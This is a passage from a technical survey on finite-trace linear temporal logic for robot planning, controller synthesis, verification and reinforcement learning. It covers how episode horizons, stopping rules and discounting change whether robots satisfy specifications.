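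Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart instead consider every possible infinite continuation of the run. As Bauer and Haslum summarise the method, the verdict is "true" if all continuations satisfy the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A four-valued version divides the inconclusive cases into "possibly true" and "possibly false", using the LTLf verdict. For the interrupted run, the results are:

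| Clause | LTLf | Weak | Strong | Three-valued | Four-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F delivered | true | true | true | true | true |
| G ¬collision | true | true | false | inconclusive | possibly true |
| G(spill → F clean) | false | true | false | inconclusive | possibly false |
| All three together | false | true | false | inconclusive | possibly false |

If the robot had hit someone before the operator switched it off, the collision clause and the whole formula would be false under every method.

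A three-valued verdict may stay inconclusive however long the robot runs. No finite run can make the delivery formula conclusively true, because the robot could still collide with something later. Bauer and Haslum mention that a planner could accept only plans with the verdict "true", but such a planner would reject every plan for this formula. The designer could ask for ¬collision U delivered instead, which becomes conclusively true on delivery. The patrol formula GF a ∧ GF b is inconclusive on every finite run.

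The weak reading is simpler because it doesn't compare continuations, but it can miss contradictions. For example, F(p ∧ ¬p) can never be true, and it is false from the first step under the three-valued method. Under the weak reading it is true on every finite run, because both p and ¬p count as true after the cut.

Bombardelli and Tonetta (2023), in *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces*, use the weak reading for software components that may stop running, for example because they crash. If an infinite run satisfies a formula, so does every finite prefix of that run, so a component doesn't violate its specification merely by stopping. In one example, a component keeps trying to send a message over a network, and another component reports a failure if the first stops running. It is then possible to check that the whole system always either delivers the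 message or reports a failure, even though the sender may not finish its work. They also apply the approach to a car's emergency brake, which has a watchdog in case the brake actuator stops working.

A planner can use open verdicts while extending a plan. Bauer and Haslum describe one automaton that checks whether the plan would satisfy the goal if it stopped now, and another that detects when no continuation can satisfy it. Both automata process each new state in constant time. The common alternative, formula progression, rewrites the goal after every step into a formula for what remains to be done, and that formula can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

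*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Its method labels every part of an LTLf formula as true, false or open at each step. If an agent has to collect keys A and B and has found only key A, then F keyA is true, while F keyB and the whole task are open. A log of these labels would show what an interrupted robot had already done, which a single "false" would hide. The order in which the labels change also shows which key the agent collected first.

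A task can be "open" even when it cannot be completed. Brindise and colleagues' algorithm can leave a contradiction such as φ ∧ ¬φ open, which they accept because they want to track progress, not prove properties. They also allow continuations that the robot could not carry out, so a delivery can stay open when the robot's battery is empty and nobody will recharge it. They present the method as a basis for future work and have not yet tested extensively whether it improves learning.

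### Asking which prefixes satisfy a formula

For a robot that really does run forever, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, avoid choosing a last step. In their logic LTLf+, the designer writes an LTLf formula and states which prefixes of the infinite run have to satisfy it. A prefix is the part of the run from its first step up to some later one. There are four options, and they change the meaning of the cleaning clause considerably:

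| Symbol | Prefixes that must satisfy the formula | Meaning for G(spill → F clean) |
|---|---|---|
| ∃ | at least one | a run that starts without a spill passes, whatever happens later |
| ∀ | every one | the robot must clean each spill in the same step in which it appears |
| ∀∃ | infinitely many | the robot must eventually clean every spill |
| ∃∀ | all but finitely many | from some point on, no spill is still waiting at the end of a step |

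Only ∀∃ gives the clause its LTL meaning. With ∃, the clause can be true merely because nobody has spilled anything yet. Designers can combine the four kinds of statement with "and", "or" and "not", so the delivery task becomes

∃(F delivered) ∧ ∀(G ¬collision) ∧ ∀∃(G(spill → F clean))

For the patrol, let "last" stand for N false, which is true only at the last step of a prefix. The task is then

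∀∃ F(a ∧ last) ∧ ∀∃ F(b ∧ last)

Infinitely many prefixes must end in room a, and infinitely many must end in room b, so the robot has to keep returning to both. Dropping "last" would leave ∀∃ F a, which is true after a single visit because every later prefix contains that visit. The designer also needs a separate ∀∃ for each room, since no prefix can end in both. GF a is true on a finite trace exactly when the trace ends in room a. This makes it a poor objective for a finite episode, but it also means the first half can be written ∀∃(GF a).

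Aminof and colleagues prove that LTLf+ expresses exactly the same properties as LTL. To synthesise a controller, they translate each LTLf part into a deterministic finite automaton. For ∀∃, the run must visit the automaton's final states infinitely often, and for ∃∀, it may visit non-final states only finitely often. For ∃, reaching a final state once is enough, and for ∀, leaving the final states once is a permanent failure. They then combine the automata and solve a game against the environment.

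This turns final states into Büchi accepting states, the reverse of the faulty shortcut from planning. It is correct because a deterministic automaton has only one run for each trace, so if it accepts infinitely many prefixes of a trace, that run visits final states infinitely often. It also avoids making a Büchi automaton deterministic, which is a difficult step in LTL synthesis.

Synthesis from LTLf+ takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does from LTL. Checking whether a formula is satisfiable, or whether a model satisfies it, can take exponential space, compared with polynomial space for LTL. Aminof and colleagues also define PPLTL+, whose formulas are evaluated backwards from the end of each prefix. In PPLTL+, the first half of the patrol is just ∀∃ a. Synthesis from PPLTL+ takes only singly exponential time, but translating an LTLf formula into this backward form can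 make it exponentially longer.

### Translating LTL into LTLf+

Aminof and colleagues proved that every LTL formula has an equivalent in LTLf+ but gave no procedure for finding it. In August 2026, Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues published the first such procedure in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*.

The procedure starts by putting the LTL formula into a normal form from earlier work by Esparza, Rubio and Sickert. It considers every combination of which relevant subformulas are true infinitely often and which are true forever from some point on. For each one, it simplifies the original formula and adds clauses to check that the combination is the right one. With n relevant subformulas there can be 2ⁿ cases, or 32 for five subformulas, so the result can be exponentially longer than the original.

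The remaining steps replace each part of the normal form with an LTLf+ formula and have only linear complexity. The difficult part is GF σ, where σ describes something that takes several time steps. Suppose σ is pickup ∧ X(carrying U at_dropoff), so that GF σ requires the robot to make deliveries forever. Translating GF σ as ∀∃ σ, with σ read as an LTLf formula, is too weak, because if the robot makes one delivery at the start and then stands idle, every later prefix still contains that delivery and satisfies σ.

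Requiring the delivery to finish at the last step of the prefix is not enough either. Suppose the robot picks up a parcel once and then stands at the drop-off forever, still carrying it. Each new step gives another prefix that starts with the pickup and ends at the drop-off, so one delivery counts infinitely often. Weinhuber and colleagues therefore count only the earliest step at which σ is complete for each starting point. They call this tight completion and write it as

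tight(σ) = σ ∧ (last ∨ ¬chop(σ))

where chop(σ) means that σ was already true without the final step. GF σ then becomes ∀∃ F(tight(σ)). If σ is the single proposition a, chop(a) is also a, and tight(a) simplifies to a ∧ last. The translation of GF a is therefore the same formula as in the patrol above.

The procedure also has to use the strong next (X) for things that must happen and the weak next (N) for rules that must not be broken. The wrong choice can give a formula the same truth value on every finite trace. For example, F N p is always true and G X p is always false.

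Although the formula can become exponentially longer, the size of the final deterministic automaton is at most doubly exponential in the length of the original formula, the same bound as for a direct translation from LTL. The conversion could still speed up synthesis considerably in practice, because software can reduce each finite automaton to its unique smallest version before combining them.

Weinhuber and colleagues implemented the translation with Spot, a software library for LTL and automata. For formulas that combine only safety rules and goals to reach once, such as F delivered ∧ G ¬collision, their program skips both the normal form and tight completion. They report no running times and leave practical use of the full translation to future work, so it is not yet clear whether the full translation is faster than the best existing LTL tools, which already use the same normal form.

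## How the horizon and the choice of when to stop change success

Under finite-trace semantics, the length of an episode is part of the task. A robot that behaves the same way throughout can satisfy a formula in 90% of short episodes but only 37% of long ones. If the robot decides when an episode ends, it can also choose to stop when the formula is true.

### The same robot at different horizons

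A robot with a 0.1% chance of a collision at each step satisfies G ¬collision over an episode of H steps with probability 0.999^H, which is 0.905 for H = 100 and 0.368 for H = 1,000. If the episode never ends, the probability is 0, because a constant risk leads to a collision sooner or later.

A longer horizon has the opposite effect on F goal. If the robot has a 1% chance of reaching the goal at each step, independently of collisions, it gets there within H steps with probability 1 − 0.99^H. The combined task, F goal ∧ G ¬collision, therefore has probability

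(1 − 0.99^H) × 0.999^H

The probability that the robot reaches the goal within H steps and avoids collision for all H steps rises at first as H grows, because the robot has more time to reach the goal. It later falls, because the robot has usually reached the goal already and each extra step mainly adds a risk of collision. The probability peaks at 0.72 when H = ln(1 + ln 0.99 / ln 0.999) / (−ln 0.99), or about 239 steps.

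| H | G ¬collision | F goal | F goal ∧ G ¬collision | ¬collision U goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.395 | 0.376 | 0.386 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.634 | 0.574 | 0.609 |
| 239 | 0.787 | 0.909 | 0.716 | 0.845 |
| 500 | 0.606 | 0.993 | 0.602 | 0.906 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.910 |
| no end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.910 |

The last column forbids collisions only before the robot reaches the goal. A longer horizon can't lower this probability, which levels off at 0.91.

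The horizon can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a fast robot is twice as likely as the robot above, the careful one, to reach the goal at each step (2%) and twice as likely to collide (0.2%). The fast robot is more likely to satisfy F goal ∧ G ¬collision at H = 100 (0.71 against 0.57), but less likely at H = 500 (0.37 against 0.60). The careful robot becomes the more likely of the two at H = 169.

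On ¬collision U goal, the fast robot succeeds more often at every horizon, so the reversal comes entirely from collisions after the goal. A designer who uses the first formula with H = 500 also requires the robot to stay safe for hundreds of steps after it reaches the goal. That may be right for a robot that stays among people, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

### Robot experiments that change the horizon

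Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, face a similar trade-off with a simulated mobile robot that must reach a goal within T steps without entering a hazard first. They start from a base policy and train a new one for better task performance, never letting it make any action more than α times as likely as the base policy does. They prove that the new policy violates the property with probability at most

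ε(T) × α^T

where ε(T) is an upper bound on the base policy's own violation probability, estimated from sampled runs. When T is very short, the base policy often runs out of time, so ε(T) is large. When T is long, the second factor dominates. For α = 1.01, α^T is 1.2 at T = 21 and 2.7 at T = 100. For α = 1.246, it is about 100 at T = 21 and more than three billion at T = 100. For every α above 1 that they plot, the bound is lowest somewhere between T = 0 and T = 100, the episode length they had used in training.

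The experiments use T = 21 because this value permits the largest α when the bound may be as high as 1. A bound of 1 on a probability guarantees nothing, so this choice illustrates the method but does not certify the robot. Shortening T also makes the task stricter, since T is the deadline for reaching the goal.

Longer horizons can also lower scores by making a task harder to learn. *TGPO* (2025) tests methods on signal temporal logic tasks with horizons from 50 to 1,000 steps in a simulation with linear dynamics. Three reinforcement-learning baselines did well at short horizons but had much lower success rates at long ones. The paper's own method kept a high success rate, and the success rates of two trajectory-optimisation methods stayed steady when the horizon grew tenfold. The long tasks were therefore still achievable, and the baselines scored lower because they had trouble learning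 them.

*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) also lengthens standard robot-arm tasks tenfold, partly to represent robots that choose actions more frequently. The horizon is measured in steps, so 1,000 steps last 100 seconds at ten actions per second but 10 seconds at a hundred. An evaluator who compares two robots at the same H should check that the episodes last equally long. Both experiments measure how well methods perform on longer tasks, so they don't isolate the effect in the table above, where the robot behaves the same way and only the cut-off changes.

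### Triggers that come too late

The delivery robot's cleaning clause, G(spill → F clean), is sensitive to the horizon for another reason. Suppose the corridor has exactly one spill per episode, equally likely to appear at any of the H steps, and the robot always finishes cleaning 10 steps later. If the spill appears during the last 10 steps, the episode ends before the robot finishes cleaning, so the clause is false. The robot therefore satisfies the clause with probability (H − 10)/H, which is 0.95 for H = 200, 0.8 for H = 50 and 0 for H = 10.

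The horizon H can determine whether a learner cleans at all. Suppose the corridor is otherwise safe, and a detour without spills satisfies the whole formula 90% of the time. The corridor is the better route only if (H − 10)/H is above 0.9, so the optimal policy cleans when H is above 100 and takes the detour when H is below 100. As H drops below 100, the share of successes that involve no cleaning jumps from 0 to 1, even though the building and the robot's skill are unchanged.

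If the robot can switch routes during an episode, it can do better still by working in the corridor and leaving for the last 10 steps. It then avoids spills for 5% of the episode when H = 200 and for half of it when H = 20. When H = 10, it never enters the corridor. To do this, the policy must take the time step as an input, as Bacchiani's policies do. Without that input, it can't distinguish early spills from late ones, so it must either accept some failures or avoid the corridor throughout.

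This kind of edge effect might have contributed to Bacchiani's Taxi result, in which every learner avoided the maintenance warning in 22-step episodes. Repeating the experiment with several horizons would show whether any learner accepts the warning when given more time.

A designer can exempt late spills by adding a proposition "late" that is true during the last 10 steps and writing G((spill ∧ ¬late) → F clean). The robot then has no reason to leave the corridor early, but it also has no reason to clean a late spill. In a simulator, the designer can instead stop creating spills 10 steps before the cut-off, so the robot has time to clean every spill it meets.

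Ending each episode at a random time is only a partial remedy. If an episode has a 0.5% chance of ending after each step, it lasts 200 steps on average and the robot can't tell when the end is near. But after each spill, there is still about a 5% chance that the episode will end before the robot has cleaned it up, so the robot always has a small reason to avoid spills.

### Cut-offs, terminal states and robots that stop themselves

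Every episode so far has ended at a fixed time limit. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for robot policies that follow written instructions, likewise measures success as the probability of completing a task within a finite horizon. A fixed cut-off does not depend on the robot's progress, so a failure may mean only that the robot was slow.

Other episodes end when the robot reaches a terminal state, such as the goal. The trace then contains nothing that happens afterwards, so a brief success looks the same as a lasting one. To test how much this matters, *SPECOLA* (2026) reran 47 simulated runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The benchmark had counted all 47 as successes on a two-mug task. In the reruns, the policy kept acting for 20 more steps, or one second, after the goal first became true. The goal stayed true throughout that second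 in only 16 runs. In one of the others, the mug touched the plate while the gripper was still holding it, and the robot then lifted the mug again by 26.5 mm.

Each rerun matched the original exactly up to the first success, so the difference comes only from stopping later. The other 31 runs were not necessarily failures, because a robot that lifts a mug again may still put it down properly. *SPECOLA* concludes only that some of the successes were premature and that some of the runs may deserve to count as failures.

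A stricter LTLf formula would not have helped if the trace still ended at the first success. FG goal depends only on the last step of a finite trace, which here is the step where the goal first holds, so F goal and FG goal would both have given 47 successes. The evaluator has to let the episode continue past that step to find out whether the mug stays on the plate.

The robot may also decide when to stop. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) requires every strategy to include a stop action, and the finite trace consists of the steps before it. An acceptance reward gives such a robot a reason to stop as soon as its trace satisfies the formula, because continuing can only put that success at risk. Suppose the delivery robot hands over its parcel at step 40 and has met no spills. Stopping then guarantees success, whereas working for another 100 steps with a 0.1% risk of collision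 at each lowers the satisfaction probability to 0.905, even if the robot cleans every spill in time.

Stopping after the delivery is sensible for a courier but not for a robot that should look after the building until the evening. The designer of that second robot can require the trace to end after the shift with

F(shift_over ∧ ¬X true)

Since ¬X true holds only at the last step, this formula is true only if the shift is over when the robot stops. The robot doesn't control the clock, so a synthesis tool can guarantee the task only by assuming that the shift eventually ends. A robot that chooses when to stop can undermine such assumptions.

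### Stopping while the door is shut

In the endless doorway game, the robot had to stay beside the door forever to make the assumption GF open false. A robot that can stop only has to do so while the door is shut, because GF open over a finite trace means that the door is open at the last step. The robot then doesn't have to make any deliveries. If the door is shut at the start, it can stop immediately.

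The robot can also make other assumptions false by choosing when to stop. F open is false if the robot stops before the door first opens. G(open → X open), the assumption that an open door stays open, is false if the robot stops while the door is open, because the strong next requires another step. On a finite trace, GF open requires the door to be open at the last step, which G(open → X open) forbids. If a designer assumes both, no finite trace satisfies the assumptions, so the robot succeeds whenever it stops, even if it has done nothing.

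Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, illustrate the problem with a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot has to clean a living room and a bedroom, but it may not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. The cat is always in exactly one of the two rooms, and it could stay in a dirty one forever, so the designer adds the assumption that it eventually leaves each room:

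F ¬cat_in_bedroom ∧ F ¬cat_in_living_room

The designer expects the robot to vacuum the room without the cat, wait for the cat to move, and then vacuum the other room. But if the specification is "assumptions imply guarantees" over a finite trace, the robot can end the run at its first step. The cat has had no time to leave the room it is in, so the assumption that it leaves is false, and the specification is satisfied even if both rooms are still dirty.

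### Judging the assumption over the whole run

Camacho and colleagues remove this loophole by giving the two halves of the specification different semantics. In *constrained LTLf synthesis*, the objective is an LTLf formula about the trace up to the point where the robot stops. The assumption is an LTL formula about the infinite run, which continues after that point. A strategy wins if it meets two conditions:

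- The robot eventually stops in every run where the assumption holds.
- Whenever the robot stops, its trace satisfies the objective.

Stopping at the first step now fails because the rooms stay dirty and the cat can still leave each one later. The intended strategy wins. If the cat never leaves a dirty room, the robot waits forever, which the first condition allows because the assumption is false in that run.

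The ordinary implication can also make an impossible task look possible. Suppose a door starts shut and will eventually open, and the robot has to collect a signature from someone who may never come. No strategy can guarantee the signature, and constrained synthesis correctly reports this. A synthesis tool using the implication over finite traces would return a strategy that stops at step 0, before the door has opened.

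The two problems also differ in how long the robot may need. If an ordinary LTLf task is achievable, the robot has a strategy that finishes within a fixed number of steps, at most the number of states in the formula's deterministic automaton. Camacho and colleagues prove that constrained tasks may have no such limit. Suppose a robot must press a button, but only once a door is open, and the only assumption is F open, meaning that the door eventually opens. The door could first open at step H + 1 for any cut-off H an evaluator chooses, without breaking the assumption. A designer who wants to test this robot in fixed episodes needs a stronger assumption with a deadline, such as "the door opens within 50 steps".

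Some assumptions can be used in an ordinary implication. Camacho and colleagues prove that the implication gives the right answer about whether a task is achievable if the assumption belongs to the safe fragment of LTL, which has no "eventually" or "until", and the designer replaces every X in it with N. The assumption that open doors stay open then becomes G(open → N open), which is false only if an open door closes within the trace, so stopping while the door is open no longer violates it.

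For the remaining assumptions, an engineer can translate the whole problem into LTL. This has the same doubly exponential worst case as LTLf synthesis, but LTL tools are much slower in practice. In *LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions*, Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) avoid the translation for assumptions of the form GF α or FG α, where the environment controls every proposition in α. They turn the objective into a finite automaton and solve a game on it. The robot wins if it reaches an accepting state at least once or if the assumption fails over the infinite run. Their method solved more test cases than standard LTL synthesis and took less time.

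A robot can still block its environment when assumptions are judged over the infinite run. The robot that parks in the doorway forever makes GF open false, so it also wins under constrained synthesis. Camacho and colleagues warn of a similar case in which the assumption describes the effects of the robot's actions. If the designer words it carelessly, the robot can simultaneously perform two actions with conflicting effects, and the environment can't produce both effects.

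*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) excludes such cases with a condition much like well-separation. It accepts a formula as an assumption only if the environment can make it true whatever the robot does. The two doorway assumptions fail this test. Zhu and colleagues' assumptions always pass because the robot has no influence over α, but for the same reason they can't describe a door that reacts to the robot's position.

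A later approach avoids the problem of the last step by judging prefixes of the infinite run. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) offers two of the options that LTLf+ later included, "at least one prefix" and "every prefix", for both the robot's task and the environment. The assumption "some prefix satisfies F open" means the door opens at least once during the infinite run, so the robot can't falsify it by finishing early. The algorithms cover only certain combinations of these statements.

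### Verifying controllers that stop and controllers that run on

After synthesis, an engineer may want to check independently that a controller satisfies its LTLf formula. Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* that the difficulty of this check depends on whether the controller ever stops. A terminating controller ends the run when it enters a terminal state, and the complete trace must satisfy the formula. A non-terminating controller runs forever, and by the usual definition its run satisfies the formula if at least one finite prefix does.

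Suppose the task is F delivered ∧ G ¬collision, and a robot delivers its parcel at step 40 and hits a shelf at step 60. If the controller is non-terminating, the run counts as correct because the prefix ending at step 40 satisfies the formula. A terminating controller would succeed if it stopped at step 40, but if it was still running at step 60, its trace would include the collision and fail. An engineer who learns only that a non-terminating controller "satisfies G ¬collision" knows very little, since any run without a collision at its first step has a prefix that satisfies G ¬collision.

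The definitions also require different counterexamples. A model checker can refute a terminating controller with one complete finite run that violates the formula, but to refute a non-terminating controller it needs an infinite run in which every prefix violates the formula. Bansal and colleagues prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete for terminating controllers, as it is for ordinary LTL, and EXPSPACE-complete, which is exponentially harder, for non-terminating ones. LTLf is therefore not always easier to work with than LTL.

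The extra difficulty arises because an LTLf formula can describe the last few steps of a trace, and every step of an infinite run is the last step of some prefix. Bansal and colleagues construct a formula about n-bit words that appear before and after a marker. It requires that if the trace ends with such a word after the marker, the same word also appeared before it. When every prefix has to satisfy the formula, every word after the marker must have appeared before it, so an automaton must remember exactly which words came before. There are 2ⁿ possible words and 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of words, although the length of the formula grows only with the square of n. For n = 4, there are 16 words and 65,536 sets.

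Terminating and non-terminating controllers are equally hard to synthesize, but most tools produce non-terminating ones because these match a standard machine format. Bansal and colleagues recommend switching to terminating controllers because they are easier to verify. Their argument is based on the worst case. They also identify a restricted class of formulas for which the automaton is only singly exponential, so the difference in verification difficulty may be smaller for simple robot tasks.

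In practice, robots also need controllers that terminate. A non-terminating controller does not signal when its run has satisfied the formula, so the rest of the robot's software can't use it to time docking or the start of the next job. Each further step may also cause a collision that the verified formula does not cover.

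## Infinite-trace objectives trained and tested in finite episodes

A robot on permanent patrol has no last step at which to judge its task. The designer can keep the infinite-trace meaning of GF p, that p is true infinitely often, but training runs and tests still have to stop, and no finite run can determine whether GF p holds. Whether p was true at every step of the run or at none, the infinite trace satisfies GF p if p is true at every later step and violates it if p is never true again. The same is true of FG p.

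An engineer who knows how the robot and its surroundings behave can sometimes tell from a finite run whether the formula holds. Suppose the system is deterministic and the robot's choices depend only on the current state of the product of robot and automaton. Once the robot returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever, so the engineer only has to check whether p occurs in the loop. A reinforcement learner starts without this knowledge. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) point out in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* that a finite run gives such a learner evidence, but not proof, that a policy satisfies the formula.

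### Rewards for accepting visits

The usual training method translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Its only choices are "jumps", which change the automaton's state without a step in the environment. For FG charger, the automaton stays in its first state until the policy chooses to jump, in effect predicting that the robot will be at the charger from then on. The automaton then stays in an accepting state while the robot is at the charger and moves to a failure state the first time the robot is away. The two-room patrol needs no jumps, and its automaton visits an accepting state once per completed round.

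The policy treats jumps as extra actions, and the learner receives a reward of 1 for each accepting visit. An endless run could collect infinitely many rewards, so the learner multiplies a reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In practice, the learner runs the policy for H steps, updates it, resets the robot and starts again.

These rewards are rare early in training because the robot earns nothing until it completes a whole round. Voloshin and colleagues reuse each recorded move as if the automaton had been in every other state, which they can do because the learner knows the automaton completely, though not the environment. A robot that wanders into room b without having visited room a can then still learn how to finish a round. This clearly sped up learning in all of their four simulated environments except a driving simulator.

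### When the less reliable policy earns more

Suppose a robot has to keep returning to an inspection post. Under policy A, the robot takes a lift that reaches the post with probability 0.5 and otherwise jams forever. If the robot reaches the post, it stays there and makes an accepting visit at every step. Under policy B, the robot walks a loop that always passes the post at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on. Policy A satisfies the task with probability 0.5 and policy B with probability 1.

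With γ = 0.99, visiting at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so A's expected return is 50. B's return is 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5. A learner that maximises this return therefore takes the lift. Counting visits without discounting doesn't help, since A averages 50 visits in 100 steps and B makes 10.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the error slightly worse. A's return is 4.8 times B's at γ = 0.99, and the ratio approaches 5 as γ approaches 1, because A makes five times as many visits per step on average. B's return is higher only when γ is about 0.5 or less, and rewards ten steps ahead then have almost no weight.

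Voloshin and colleagues use a similar example, in which the safe action leads to a visit every second step and the risky one leads, with probability α, to a visit at every step. They state that the learner prefers the risky action for any γ when α is between 1/2 and 1. Their formula gives a narrower condition, γ > 1/α − 1, but this covers most commonly used discount factors. At α = 0.99, it holds for any γ above roughly 0.01.

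### Discounting only at accepting visits

As a remedy, Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting, which applies γ once per accepting visit and ignores the steps in between. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however long the robot takes to make them. Every run that satisfies the task is then worth 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, B earns 100 and A still earns 50, so B now correctly ranks above A.

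Multiplying a policy's return V by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1 that approximates its satisfaction probability. Voloshin and colleagues prove that

Pr(satisfied) ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ Pr(satisfied) + ln(1/γ) · O

where O is the average number of accepting visits on runs that fail. For A and B the estimate is exact, because A's failed runs contain no visits and B has no failed runs. It can be far off for a policy that does well for a long time before failing. Suppose policy C walks the same loop as B but has a 0.1% chance of breaking down permanently after each visit. It will break down sooner or later, so its satisfaction probability is 0, although it makes 1,000 visits on average first.

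| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected visits in 100 steps | 50 | 10 | 9.96 |
| Return with ordinary discounting, γ = 0.99 | 50 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| (1 − γ)V with eventual discounting, γ = 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| (1 − γ)V with eventual discounting, γ = 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Return with eventual discounting, γ = 0.99, cut off after 100 steps | 31.7 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

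At γ = 0.99, eventual discounting ranks C above A, although C is certain to fail. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects this. The policy with the highest return has a satisfaction probability at most 2 ln(1/γ) × O_max below the best achievable, where O_max is the largest O of any policy. This gap shrinks as γ approaches 1, provided that O_max is finite, which it is if the robot has finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many possible policies, some may complete arbitrarily many rounds before failing, and then the bound gives no guarantee. Voloshin and colleagues note that computers have finite precision and so can represent only finitely many policies, but the largest O among those could still be too big for the bound to be useful.

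In the last row of the table, the learner adds up rewards only to the end of a 100-step episode. A scores higher again, because B has had time for only ten visits. B overtakes A when episodes are longer than 680 steps. At γ = 0.9999, the threshold rises to about 69,000 steps, so a discount factor that makes the objective more accurate also requires much longer episodes. The policy-gradient version of Voloshin and colleagues' method sums rewards only up to the cut-off. Their Q-learning version updates from single moves and includes an estimate of the next state's value, so it can take later visits into account if it doesn't treat the cut-off as the end of the task.

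The experiments on eventual discounting do not test whether it finds more reliable policies, because the baseline was the same method without the reused moves. The final policies were judged by looking at sample runs, and the paper describes measuring the satisfaction probability as an open problem outside finite state and action spaces.

Eventual discounting also does not reward speed, so a robot that delivers a parcel after 10,000 steps receives the same return as one that delivers it after ten. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, illustrate the discounting error with their own version of the lift problem but still train with ordinary discounting, accepting a somewhat lower satisfaction probability in exchange for efficient policies. They explain how to add eventual discounting to their method but leave the experiment to future work.

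### What finite samples can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, analyze how much experience a learner needs, even with a correct objective, to meet the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

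They prove that a learner can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. For example, "p is true now and at the next step" is finitary, but GF p is not. F goal and G ¬collision are not finitary either, because the goal or the collision may come arbitrarily late.

The argument uses two environments that a learner cannot tell apart. Imagine a robot in front of a closed door with two buttons. In one building, each press of button 1 opens the door with probability p, and each press of button 2 locks it forever with probability p. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. Every other press does nothing. For the task F open, always pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1 and always pressing the wrong one never succeeds. Until a press has had some effect,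 the robot can only guess which building it is in. The chance of seeing an effect within N presses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and from this Yang and colleagues derive that the learner needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 presses if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of presses chosen in advance is enough for every building.

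Yang and colleagues extend this to all other formulas that are not finitary. Each such formula has one verdict if some pattern repeats forever and the opposite verdict if the run leaves that pattern in a certain way, however many times it has already repeated. For GF p, the pattern is "p is true at every step". While the robot waits, p is true. One button may then lead to a room where p stays true, and the other to a room where p is never true again. Letting the learner try any action in any state, as in a simulator, does not remove the problem.

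The theorem is consistent with successful learning in a given building. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on the two-button problem with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as samples increased, but smaller values of p required many more samples. A user who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell how likely a learner is to have found a near-optimal policy after a given number of samples.

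### Ways around the negative result

Yang and colleagues sorted the existing alternatives by which part of the standard they give up. A designer can choose a finitary objective, for example by replacing F delivered with "delivered within 200 steps". An algorithm can report the best ε it can establish, though this may be 1, which guarantees nothing. It can also rely on extra knowledge, such as a lower limit on the transition probabilities. If the robot in front of the door is told that p is at least 0.01, the lower bound above can no longer grow without limit. The last option is to replace the objective with a discounted version that approaches LTL as γ approaches 1, or with a different logic, as Littman and colleagues did with GLTL. Yang and colleagues conjectured that the discounted versions are PAC-learnable at any fixed setting.

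In 2024 Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi published a PAC algorithm for LTL and the wider class of omega-regular objectives. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites this work. Given the 2021 theorem, the algorithm's sample bound must depend on some property of the environment other than the number of states and actions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) reports the first near-optimal sample guarantees for its class of recurrence tasks, assuming the learner can sample any action in any state. It leaves omega-regular objectives and multiple constraints to future work.

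Other researchers replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an endless run, as in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025). A reward of 1 per accepting visit would not work here either, because A averages 0.5 visits per step and B only 0.1. The reward has to be constructed differently. Le and colleagues published a translation in 2024 that preserves which policies are optimal. Brindise and colleagues credit it with asymptotic guarantees, which ensure success in the limit but do not establish when a user can stop training.

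*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies algorithms for certifying that a given policy satisfies its specification. Under its definition, an algorithm succeeds only if, after a certain number of steps, each certificate is valid with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on δ and on the sizes of the environment, policy and specification. The paper focuses on reaching a goal with probability 1, which is a simpler task than patrolling endlessly. Evaluators still rely on test runs for robots trained with neural networks.

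### Counting rounds in a fixed test

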